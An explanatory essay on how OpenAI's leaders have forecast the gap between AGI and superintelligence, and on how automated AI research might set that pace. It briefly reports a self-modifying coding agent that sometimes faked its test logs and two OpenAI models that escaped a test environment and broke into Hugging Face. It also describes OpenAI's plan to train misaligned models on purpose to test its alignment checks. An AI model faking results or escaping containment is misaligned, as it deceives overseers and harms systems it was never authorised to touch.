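# How fast OpenAI's leaders expect superintelligence to follow AGI

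## What did OpenAI say in 2023 about the step from AGI to superintelligence?

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In May, Altman, Greg Brockman (now OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist until 2024) described superintelligence in *Governance of superintelligence* as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". OpenAI's leaders have since given many dates for both, but they have seldom said how long they expect the step between them to take. A figure for the gap therefore usually has to be inferred by subtracting one date from another, and is not a forecast by anyone at the company.

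A timeline is the time left until AGI or another named level of ability arrives. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from AGI to much more powerful systems. It is slow if it takes years and fast if it takes months or less. A long timeline can go with a fast takeoff. For example, AGI might be thirty years away, and superintelligence might follow it within a week. A compute overhang is a stock of existing computing power that a new method could use at once, making capability increase suddenly rather than gradually.

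Some researchers measure takeoff from an earlier point than OpenAI does. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a model by Tom Davidson that deals mainly with progress up to human-level AI. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within a year after that. OpenAI uses "takeoff" only for that last step, which takes a year or less in Davidson's forecast.

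Altman's forecasts also need to be separated from his preferences, because he sometimes stated them together. In January 2023, the journalist Connie Loizos asked him how far away AGI was. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he answered in a single sentence that a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the world "I think we're heading to", the safest world, and the one "I most hope for".

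### The two-by-two grid

A month later, Altman put the same idea in writing in a footnote to his February essay. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, reprinted the essay with its footnotes as *Sam Altman: Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that AGI could come soon or late and that the takeoff after it could be slow or fast, which makes four combinations. He said "many of us" at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. He didn't give a probability for any of the four.

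The footnote has no numbers, but Altman gave some in March 2023, in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He asked Fridman to imagine a takeoff that begins the following year or in twenty years, and that lasts one year or ten, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The end dates below are calculated from those figures.

| | Takeoff lasts one year | Takeoff lasts ten years |
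|---|---|---|
| Takeoff begins in 2024 | ends about 2025 | ends about 2034 (Altman's "safest" quadrant) |
| Takeoff begins in 2043 | ends about 2044 | ends about 2053 |

These numbers were only meant to set up a question, and Altman immediately added that the slow case could just as well be five years. Still, they are the closest he came in these 2023 statements to defining "slow." He used "fast" more loosely. A few minutes earlier, when Fridman brought up fast takeoff, Altman had suggested it meant "in days."

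He then called slow takeoff with short timelines "the most likely good world" and said that OpenAI optimized itself to have the most impact in that world. This is a weaker claim than the one he had made to Loizos, because that world could be the most likely good one even if good outcomes and slow takeoffs were both unlikely. He also said he was very afraid of fast takeoffs.

In the main text of the February essay, Altman wrote that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and that progress would probably continue from there, possibly at the rate of the past decade for a long time. But he treated AI that can speed up science as a special case. He wrote that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress might bring major changes surprisingly fast, and that even if the transition started slowly, "we expect it to happen pretty quickly in the final stages".

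OpenAI expected the transition to finish quickly, even if it started slowly, but did not say how long it would take. This fits the preferred quadrant's slow takeoff less well than it first appears, because progress would be gradual around AGI, when the systems are weakest, and quick near superintelligence, when people would most want time to check their work.

Neither AGI nor superintelligence had a clear threshold, either. Altman told Loizos that the arrival of AGI would be blurry and that people would have "hugely different opinions" about when to declare it. He told Fridman that a system must be able to add significantly to scientific knowledge to count as a superintelligence. Some people would use that ability as a test for AGI, and it is a lower bar than the definition of superintelligence he signed two months later. Someone who declares AGI late and superintelligence early could therefore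 conclude that the gap was short, given the same events.

### From "within the next ten years" to "this decade"

In the May text's only forecast, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever said it was "conceivable" that within ten years, by May 2033, AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. This is a weak claim, because "conceivable" means only that they thought it was possible.

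On July 5, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence seemed far off but that "we believe it could arrive this decade". That moves the horizon from 2033 to about 2030, though the two texts share only one author, Sutskever, and "could" expresses only a possibility. Leike and Sutskever gave no date for AGI, so readers can infer at most an upper limit on the gap. Altman had told Fridman that GPT-4, the company's newest model, was definitely not an AGI, so if superintelligence did come by 2030, the gap would have to be shorter than about six and a half years.

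In a footnote, OpenAI said it wrote about superintelligence rather than AGI to stress a much higher level of capability. It was also very uncertain how fast the technology would develop over the next few years, so it chose the harder target. This reasoning makes sense only if superintelligence might follow AGI quickly, because a company sure of a ten-year gap could align AGI first and work on aligning superintelligence later.

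### The Superalignment plan

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2023 OpenAI's main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Leike and Sutskever pointed out that this depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, and that people could not reliably do so with a system much smarter than themselves. They set up a team called Superalignment to solve the core technical problems of aligning such systems within four years. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan published that summer, Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the work, to be used over the four years.

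The team planned to build a roughly human-level "automated alignment researcher", run it on a vast amount of computing power, and let it do most of the remaining work of aligning superintelligence. (OpenAI's present goal, an automated researcher by March 2028, covers AI research in general.) To align that first system, the team would use AI to help people judge AI. Leike's example was a second model that reads a piece of code and points out a bug. A person who would have missed the bug can easily confirm it once it is pointed out. He was betting that judging alignment research is easier than producing it. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. To test the whole procedure, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its checks caught them.

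Leike wanted to hand over tasks to machines until they did 99% or 99.9% of them, which he thought would multiply research output by as much as a thousand. Even then, the automated researcher would work out how to align the next version of itself, which would do the same for a stronger one, rather than start with superintelligence.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, said that a system that is creative, plans well and understands misalignment deeply may already be dangerous, and asked what would be left for it to solve if people could align it. Leike answered that they could break the work into small, self-contained tasks that require no long-term goals. He said it was an empirical question which abilities would appear first. He also granted that a system good enough for alignment research could do ordinary machine-learning research, and so help build a more capable successor. He expected some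 delay, because large training runs usually take a few months. He also thought alignment would gain more than capabilities from the same automation, because far fewer people worked on it.

Leike thought a fast takeoff was "reasonably likely", which was at odds with the tone of Altman's grid. He compared it to game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which had improved a lot from week to week, but when Filan asked how fast he meant, he said he did not know. In his view, human researchers could not keep up with such a takeoff, and only automated ones doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week might. OpenAI's head of alignment was therefore preparing for the kind of takeoff its chief executive feared most, so the February footnote was not a settled company forecast.

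Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Quartz reported that the company moved the team's work into other research groups. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

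### The case for short timelines and a slow takeoff

OpenAI's argument for wanting AGI soon is that the longer AGI takes to arrive, the faster the takeoff is likely to be. Altman said as much to Fridman. A defender of this position can grant that a long timeline followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, because people would have time both before AGI and after it, but the argument implies that this combination is hard to get. In the footnote, Altman gave two reasons for preferring AGI soon, a smaller compute overhang and easier coordination. He also said that a slow takeoff leaves more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

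An AGI built sooner would have **less compute overhang**, meaning less spare computing power available for scaling it up. If the first AGI needs nearly all the computing power that anyone can gather, its developers cannot make it ten times larger, or run ten times as many copies, until someone builds more chips and power plants. That takes years, and outsiders can see it happening. Now suppose that the same AGI arrives ten years later. *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion* (Alexander, 2024) uses an estimate that the world's computing capacity doubles every eighteen months, or grows about a hundredfold in a decade. The later AGI would then need only about one percent of the world's capacity, leaving the rest available for larger versions.

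A version of this argument covers methods as well as machines. Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, guessed that the longer reasoning behind Altman's essay went roughly as follows. If people do a lot of AI research now, they find the easy improvements themselves, and further progress has to wait for hardware. If they hold back, an AI somewhat smarter than people might quickly find all those improvements and leap far ahead on the computers it already has.

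The premise is doubtful because it holds only if developers already use most of the world's computing capacity. By Alexander's rough figures, training GPT-4 took about one two-thousandth of that capacity for six months. This overstates how much more developers could have used, since much of the capacity is in ordinary machines that nobody could assemble for a training run. Even so, if a method had produced AGI in 2023, there would probably have been a good deal of spare hardware for scaling it up.

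The better-known objection is that Altman, who had wanted AGI early because chips were scarce, then tried to end the scarcity. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely raised the objection in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. He did not expect Altman to get the money, but calculated that one percent of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. Alexander made the same objection and wrote that people who had trusted OpenAI because of the overhang argument felt betrayed.

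OpenAI has since increased its efforts. Altman has said he wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and *Thoughts on the AI buildout* examines whether this is feasible. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) reported that the company unveiled Jalapeño, its own chip for inference (running models after training), in June 2026. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Sarah Friar described data centers, chips, models and products as one system in which each layer strengthens the next.

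OpenAI could reply that if its models use each new data center as it opens, capability rises steadily and no idle reserve of chips builds up. That reply has some merit for training, but less for what happens after AGI. A company could then move chips from its customers to a new system, and chips designed to run models are what it would need to run many copies. Slow growth in the chip supply was also supposed to keep takeoff gradual, so a company that tries to expand the supply as fast as possible is undermining its own safeguard, even if no chip sits idle.

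OpenAI's texts of 2023 suggested that AI companies might at some point have to agree to slow down. Coordination would be easier early on, when an agreement would have fewer parties. In 2023 a handful of companies led the field, all of them Western, and most of their leaders said they took the danger seriously. Later there might be more companies, in more countries, with more money at stake and less caution. Frontier training also needed so much computing power that, as Altman noted, the world would know who was doing it.

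Alexander answered that OpenAI's own speed was bringing in the rivals. DeepMind had thought it was building a lead, and OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought the same, and within months Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models, while small startups matched its image generator. A commenter under the reprinted essay said that releasing ChatGPT had probably both shortened timelines and made coordination worse. The commenter allowed that short timelines might help companies coordinate, but only if they used the time to do so. This seems to me the weakest of Altman's premises.

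A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn and adapt. Few dispute that this would make it easier to handle, but people disagree about whether OpenAI's conduct makes a slower takeoff more likely. Altman favoured releasing increasingly powerful models so that people and institutions could get used to them. Alexander replied that a company that really wanted this would release the next model only after society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from the last one. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and it was about to announce GPT-4.

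Others doubt that gradual release affects the takeoff at all. They expect a sharp change at some level of ability, however smoothly earlier products arrived. They also think safety research is so far behind that it would have years of useful catching up to do if capabilities stopped advancing. Altman thanked Nate Soares, a prominent proponent of this view, for reviewing drafts of the essay.

The best defence of the whole argument is that a year spent with very capable systems may teach more than a year spent waiting for them. Researchers can experiment on the systems they are worried about, governments tend to regulate what already exists, and the public adapts to tools it uses. Alexander, who set out this case before attacking it, observed that people who studied industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about aligning today's AI. He added that a longer takeoff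 would leave more time between the first frightening accident and the truly dangerous systems. Continuity also matters because the Superalignment plan relied on using one generation of models to help align the next, which works only if the next is not too far ahead.

Suppose that hurrying removes twelve months before AGI and adds six months to the takeoff. The trade helps only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before AGI. That could well be true, but Alexander's sources in alignment research told him that they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. One thought that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. Meanwhile, the loss of time was already visible in forecasts. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031,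 which would cut the time for alignment work from twenty years to eight, though Alexander considered the change something of an overreaction.

The six months are the doubtful figure, because a company can bring AGI forward by spending more and working faster but has much less control over how quickly stronger systems follow. If that speed depends mainly on the technology, the twelve months are lost and the takeoff is no longer than it would have been.

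## How have Sam Altman's forecasts changed since 2024?

In 2023, the only forecast for superintelligence under Altman's name was in *Governance of superintelligence*, which called it "conceivable" within ten years. On 23 September 2024, he gave his own estimate in *The Intelligence Age*, writing that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)" but might take longer (Altman, 2024).

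Counting from the day of the post, Altman's "a few thousand days" would end in March 2030 if it means 2,000 days, December 2032 if 3,000, and September 2035 if 4,000. Fortune (2024) extended the range to 5,000 days, just under fourteen years. VentureBeat noted that a thousand days is about 2.7 years, but "a few thousand" means more than one thousand. The shortest natural reading, 2,000 days, roughly matches "this decade" in OpenAI's Superalignment announcement, and the longer readings end years later. The essay's range is close to the ten years in the earlier text, although the exclamation mark made it look like a dramatic shortening. The essay gives a timeframe for superintelligence, but not for AGI or the gap between the two.

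Ten weeks later, at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, Altman described the gap between AGI and superintelligence but did not say how long it would last. According to Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". The world would go on in mostly the same way, and then there would be "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". Heath added that Altman had recently suggested AGI could arrive as soon as 2025. Subtracting that from the "few thousand days" for superintelligence gives a gap of four to almost eleven years, but this inference combines two separate remarks, both about what was possible.

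Heath suspected that OpenAI's leaders were now using "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. If so, the gap between the two had grown only because AGI now meant something easier. OpenAI also had a financial interest in an early AGI, since declaring one would let it leave its profit-sharing deal with Microsoft. A month later Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported him as saying that OpenAI had five levels for measuring progress, each of which some people would call AGI.

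In *Reflections*, published that same January, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". TIME gave the traditional definition as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was now starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Altman gave no date for either, and knowing how to build AGI leaves open how long it will take to build.

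### Intelligence as a logarithm

Altman's next essay, *Three Observations* (February 2025), gives no date for AGI or superintelligence either, but it comes closest to a formula for the speed of progress. Its first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly computing power and data. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore adds the same amount of intelligence.

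Suppose superintelligence is d of these steps above AGI and resources grow tenfold every T years. The gap is then d × T years. For example, three steps and a tenfold increase every two years would make the gap six years, though Altman gave no value for d. The formula also makes a compute overhang less worrying. If a hundred times more computing power than AGI needed were available when it arrived, using all of it would add only two steps.

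The other two observations suggest faster change. Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that the value of each added step of intelligence is "super-exponential". If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, it would rise as a fixed power of resources. Super-exponential value eventually grows faster than any such power, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Intelligence could therefore climb steadily while its effects on the economy grew explosively. T could also change. AI that finds better algorithms makes the same chips go further, and a tenfold faster rate of improvement would cut the six years to about seven months. The logarithm implies a slow takeoff only if the rate of improvement stays roughly the same, and Altman's June essay is largely about why that rate might increase.

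### "The takeoff has started"

Altman (2025) began *The Gentle Singularity* by declaring that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can turn back. As OpenAI used "takeoff" in 2023, Altman's statement would mean that AGI already existed, but later in the essay he wrote only of "something close to AGI by 2025". Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, explained that people in AI also use "takeoff" for the moment when AI begins to improve itself, which fits the essay better. Takeoff in this sense starts earlier, so one that began in 2025 could last for years even if the last part, from AGI to superintelligence, took weeks.

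Altman's dated predictions are more modest. He wrote that 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Neither prediction gives a date for AGI or superintelligence. He predicted only that one person would get much more done in 2030 than in 2020, and he found it hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035.

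The essay's case for acceleration starts with research. Scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times more productive, and AI researchers could use the same tools to build better AI. Altman called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", because people still do the work and AI only helps. Kahn described an experiment that went a little further. Jeff Clune and a team at the Tokyo startup Sakana AI built a coding agent that read the logs of its test runs, made one change to its own code and took the test again. The program kept every working version, including worse ones, so that it could build on them later. After 80 generations, its score on SWE-bench, a common coding test, had risen from 20% to 50%. The improvements carried over to a different language model because the agent had rewritten the software around the model, not the model itself. The agent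 also sometimes faked its test logs.

Altman then asked what would happen if AI made it possible to do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". These are 10-fold and 120-fold speed-ups, which would shorten a ten-year takeoff to one year or one month. The 10-fold speed-up alone would turn the slow takeoff in Altman's 2023 grid into the fast one. The productivity gains he cited are much smaller, since at three times the normal speed a decade of research still takes more than three years. He also raised the larger speed-ups only as possibilities and gave no date for them. Research includes experiments that need chips and time, so progress may speed up less than the thinking does.

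Other feedback loops are slower. AI earns money, which pays for data centers that run more AI. Robots could eventually contribute too. Altman imagined people making the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, after which the robots would run the mines, trucks and factories that produce more robots, chip plants and data centers. If a chip shortage keeps the takeoff slow, machines that build chip plants would remove that limit, but building the plants would take far longer than improving software.

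### Does a smooth curve mean a slow takeoff?

Kahn placed Altman in the "slow—or at least, slowish" camp, mainly because of the essay's title. Altman's argument for the title concerns how growth looks to the people living through it. He wrote that an exponential "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve.

This is mathematically correct. Something that doubles every year will be about a thousand times larger in ten years and was about a thousand times smaller ten years ago. That holds at every point on the curve, so nobody ever reaches a bend. But the same is true of something that doubles every week. Suppose superintelligence lies ten doublings above AGI on some scale of ability. If a doubling takes a year, the gap is ten years, and if it takes a week, the gap is ten weeks. Both curves are smooth, but only the first is a slow takeoff. Smoothness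 rules out a sudden jump, but the length of the gap depends on the doubling time, which the essay never gives.

Altman also expected the rate of progress to keep accelerating, so progress may be faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the first ten take about six and a half years, and all later doublings combined take less than three and a half more. Limits on chips and energy would eventually stop this process, but it would feel smooth until near the end.

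Altman based his view that people would cope on the recent past. In 2020, he argued, the idea of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded wild, yet living through those five years was manageable. That is fair evidence about change at the speed of 2020 to 2025. But if research went ten times faster, the same amount of change might take six months, and at 120 times faster, it might take about two weeks.

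The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to Altman's essay passage by passage in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. Altman had remarked that the world was less weird than it should be. Mowshowitz answered that the world becomes weird when something is built, not when people are close to building it, and that if the takeoff had started, this was the "calm before the storm". Altman had also written that the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways, since people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz pointed out that people did those things in 1000 BCE, so he took the prediction to mean only that there will still be people.

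Mowshowitz disputed Altman's confidence that people can adapt to almost anything, arguing that they cannot adapt to changes that kill them or to competing with something sufficiently more capable. Altman expected people and machines to "merge" slowly. Mowshowitz replied that in chess, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone for only a brief period after computers began to beat people, and then the person no longer added anything. He also found Altman's safety plan empty because its first step was to solve the alignment problem, and it did not say how. The second step was to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and he asked how individual users could have so much freedom if the systems were meant to pursue what people want collectively.

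The essay partly answers these objections. Altman wrote that the world was less weird "at least so far", that whole classes of jobs would disappear, and that in other very important ways the 2030s would be wildly different from any earlier time. He put alignment before wide distribution, so the gentleness depends on solving alignment first. In the closing line he hopes, but does not forecast, that humanity will scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". These passages show that he does not deny much will change, but they do not address the chess example, which is about how long people stay useful once machines overtake them. A gentle singularity needs that period to be long, and the essay gives no reason to think it will be. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the newsletter fasterplease, treats the essay as a serious forecast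 that was also meant to persuade, and its title as part of the persuasion.

Altman's prediction that AI would produce "novel insights" in 2026 came true. In February he told an audience in New Delhi that AI systems were doing research-level mathematics and deriving new results in theoretical physics, Outlook Business reported. In August Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Astra, an OpenAI model, had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. "Novel insights" was a loose phrase, and a much smaller result could have satisfied it. The deadline for his prediction about robots is the end of 2027.

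### Earlier dates and a faster takeoff

After the essay, Altman began giving earlier dates. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, no model could do things people cannot. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) also quotes him as saying that "in another couple of years" AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own, which would start to feel like superintelligence. That December, he wrote in *Ten years* (OpenAI, 2025), a post for the company's anniversary, that OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within ten more years.

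In his New Delhi speech on 19 February 2026, Altman said that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". He also said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*. A very large number of systems no smarter than an ordinary person could fulfil this second forecast, so it is not a prediction of when superintelligence will arrive.

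| Altman's statement | Wording | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024, *The Intelligence Age* | "possible" in a few thousand days | March 2030 to September 2035 |
| September 2025, *Die Welt* | "very plausible" in another couple of years, by the test of discovery | about autumn 2027 |
| December 2025, *Ten years* | "almost certain" in ten more years | by December 2035 |
| February 2026, New Delhi | "may be" a couple of years away, early versions | about early 2028 |

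Between 2024 and 2026, the near end of Altman's range for superintelligence moved about two years earlier. The far end stayed at 2035, but he went from considering superintelligence by then possible to considering it almost certain. The near end moved partly because he used easier tests, since "early versions" and "start to feel like" describe something short of full superintelligence.

That same week in New Delhi, Altman called AGI "pretty close" at Express Adda, an event held alongside the summit according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quoted him as saying that superintelligence was "not that far off" and that "it's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought". He expected a faster takeoff because OpenAI's internal tools were already speeding up its research,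 and he found the prospect stressful.

In December 2024, Altman expected a long continuation after AGI. By February 2026, he expected a faster takeoff than before, though he gave no length for either. This is the clearest change in the record because it concerns speed and not just dates. If AGI was pretty close in February 2026 and early superintelligence was two years away, the gap between them was less than two years. That figure is an inference, and it can't be compared reliably with the four to eleven years inferred for 2024, because he used both terms somewhat differently on the two occasions.

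### In the singularity, or on the eve of it?

In July 2026, Altman said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares this with the version that the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized in 2005. Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break, with human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045. Those dates are sixteen years apart, a more explicit interval than Altman has given. In Altman's version, the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, so almost any new ability can count as a sign that it has arrived.

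Riemer and Peter (2026), two researchers at the University of Sydney, disagreed with Altman in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They used the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition of the singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself faster than people can predict or control. They argued that current systems do neither. A language model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing from what it does. Days before the podcast, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, but this did not change the models. People have to start a new training run to make a model smarter.

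That is true of any single model, but OpenAI's leaders have in mind a kind of self-improvement in which one generation of AI does the research that produces the next, and fixed settings don't prevent that. Riemer and Peter granted that models already generate training data and write code, but replied that people still start and direct the process. They were right about this in July 2026. Axios reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, and that the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement. Altman's claim was therefore premature by Vinge's definition.

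Their second argument matters more for the gap between AGI and superintelligence. They said that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. A forecaster can get around this by naming particular tasks, as OpenAI does when it defines AGI by economically valuable work. But if AGI and superintelligence are two different lists of tasks, AI may complete parts of the second before it finishes the first, and then there is no clear interval between them.

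By December 2026 Altman's claim was slightly weaker. On a podcast that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released on 6 December, he said that people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, also quoted him as saying that current models were "obviously capable of net new discovery" and that the next ones would invent things that had been impossible before. Taken literally, his three statements are out of order: past the event horizon in June 2025, inside the singularity in July 2026, and on the eve of it in December. He reported no setback in the technology, so he probably uses the word to express a mood rather than to mark a threshold, which makes it a poor guide to dates.

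In the same conversation, Altman argued for limits on self-improvement and was more careful about speed. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported his view that once models become much smarter than people, it is hard to have a strong intuition about what they can do and how quickly. Sanders added that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close, because computing power, energy and the complexity of the real world all limit it. Altman set no date for the singularity and said he could not make a confident prediction about 2029, although his New Delhi forecast was that early superintelligence might arrive in 2028.

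## How would automated AI researchers set the pace, and what has OpenAI measured?

Altman expected a faster takeoff because AI tools were already speeding up OpenAI's own research. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system does AI research that produces a better system, which then does the next round of research. Each round goes faster than the last unless something else runs short, such as chips or easy-to-find improvements. In "full" RSI, people do little or none of the work.

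Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each new AI system speeds up research and how much more research the next one needs. Suppose superintelligence is five generations of AI beyond AGI, and the first generation takes a year to develop. If each generation doubles the speed of research but the next needs 1.5 times as much of it, each takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all five take about three years. If each generation speeds up research by only 20% and the research needed grows at the same rate as before, each takes longer than the last, and all five take more than eight years. AI improves AI in both cases, so that fact alone isn't enough to predict the gap between AGI and superintelligence.

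### An intern by 2026, a researcher by 2028

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said at the same event that superintelligence might be less than a decade away, which would mean before late October 2035. If both timelines hold, superintelligence would follow the automated researcher within about seven and a half years. That upper limit is an inference from a target and a possibility. It also doesn't measure the gap between AGI and superintelligence, because an automated researcher might excel at machine learning and still be worse than people at many other jobs.

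The intern carries out tasks that people give it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the researcher would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven (2026) quotes Pachocki imagining "a whole research lab in a data center". OpenAI expects the automated researcher also to work on alignment, for which the Superalignment team had planned a separate one.

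### What OpenAI measured in 2026

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI chose and defined this target, took the measurements and judged the result itself. The definition also includes no success rate, so a system could pass whether it completes half of its multi-day tasks or nearly all of them.

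The most quoted figure is that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The ratio had been below one until June, so it more than tripled in about two and a half months. Kahn described this as more than three days of research output per human day. That overstates the data, because an agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt also adds a full workday to the count.

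Spending also grew, though unevenly. The median researcher, who had used agents only modestly at the start of the year, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Researchers also ran more experiments each in August than in any other month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI cautioned that its computing supply had grown considerably over that period, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

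Success rates come closer to measuring research itself. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and found that success generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also said that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so the multi-day tasks in its definition of an intern probably need even more. The analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may make agents look better at open-ended research than they are, because such research is often hard to score.

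OpenAI sorted the agents' output into categories to see what kinds of work researchers were handing over. The categories, developed by the research group Epoch AI, range from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Agents produced more in every category in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of their output. This measure may understate the agents' influence, since a decision to drop a project takes only a few words, while the code for it takes thousands. Still, OpenAI reported separately that people set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and those tasks distinguish a researcher from an intern.

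Other data suggest that task length may be the easier part of the second goal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half of the time doubles about every 3.6 months, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). At that rate, task length would double five times in the eighteen months between OpenAI's two deadlines. A system that could handle three-day tasks in September 2026 would then handle tasks of about 96 working days by March 2028, long enough for a substantial research project. The trend doesn't measure the separate skill of choosing a project worth four months of work.

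OpenAI concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" its research but gave no figure for the total speedup. It warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measurements.

### Why the whole moves more slowly than its parts

Computer engineers call the reason Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster, the whole runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose agents do 70 days' worth of a 100-day project ten times faster. That part shrinks to 7 days, but the other 30 days are unchanged, so the project takes 37 days and runs 2.7 times faster. If agents can speed up 95 days' worth by the same factor, the project takes 14.5 days and runs 6.9 times faster.

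In the 37-day version, the work that agents cannot speed up takes 81% of the time, up from 30%. OpenAI likewise wrote that the least automatable tasks would take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Faster agents would help little, because the project would still take 30 days even if they worked instantly.

At these speeds, a takeoff that would have lasted ten years would take 3.7 years with 70% of research automated, or about a year and a half with 95%, assuming that AI progress speeds up exactly as much as research does. Going from 70% to 95% matters almost as much as the first 70%. Companies could therefore automate most of their research and notice only a moderate acceleration, then see a much larger one as agents take over the last few tasks. Agents are still some way from taking over those last tasks. According to KIberblick, the best agents on SWE-CoWork,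 a test of coding agents published in November 2026, passed almost two thirds of the individual checks but fully solved only 8 of 101 tasks.

Computing power is the other limit that OpenAI named. Agents can write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but running the experiments still takes chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examined this limit using METR's evidence about Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. He noted that additional AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress there without a shortage of computing power holding it back. He thinks this refutes economists who expected computing power to become a bottleneck almost at once, though it still could later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, so a company with a fixed number of chips would have trouble discovering them.

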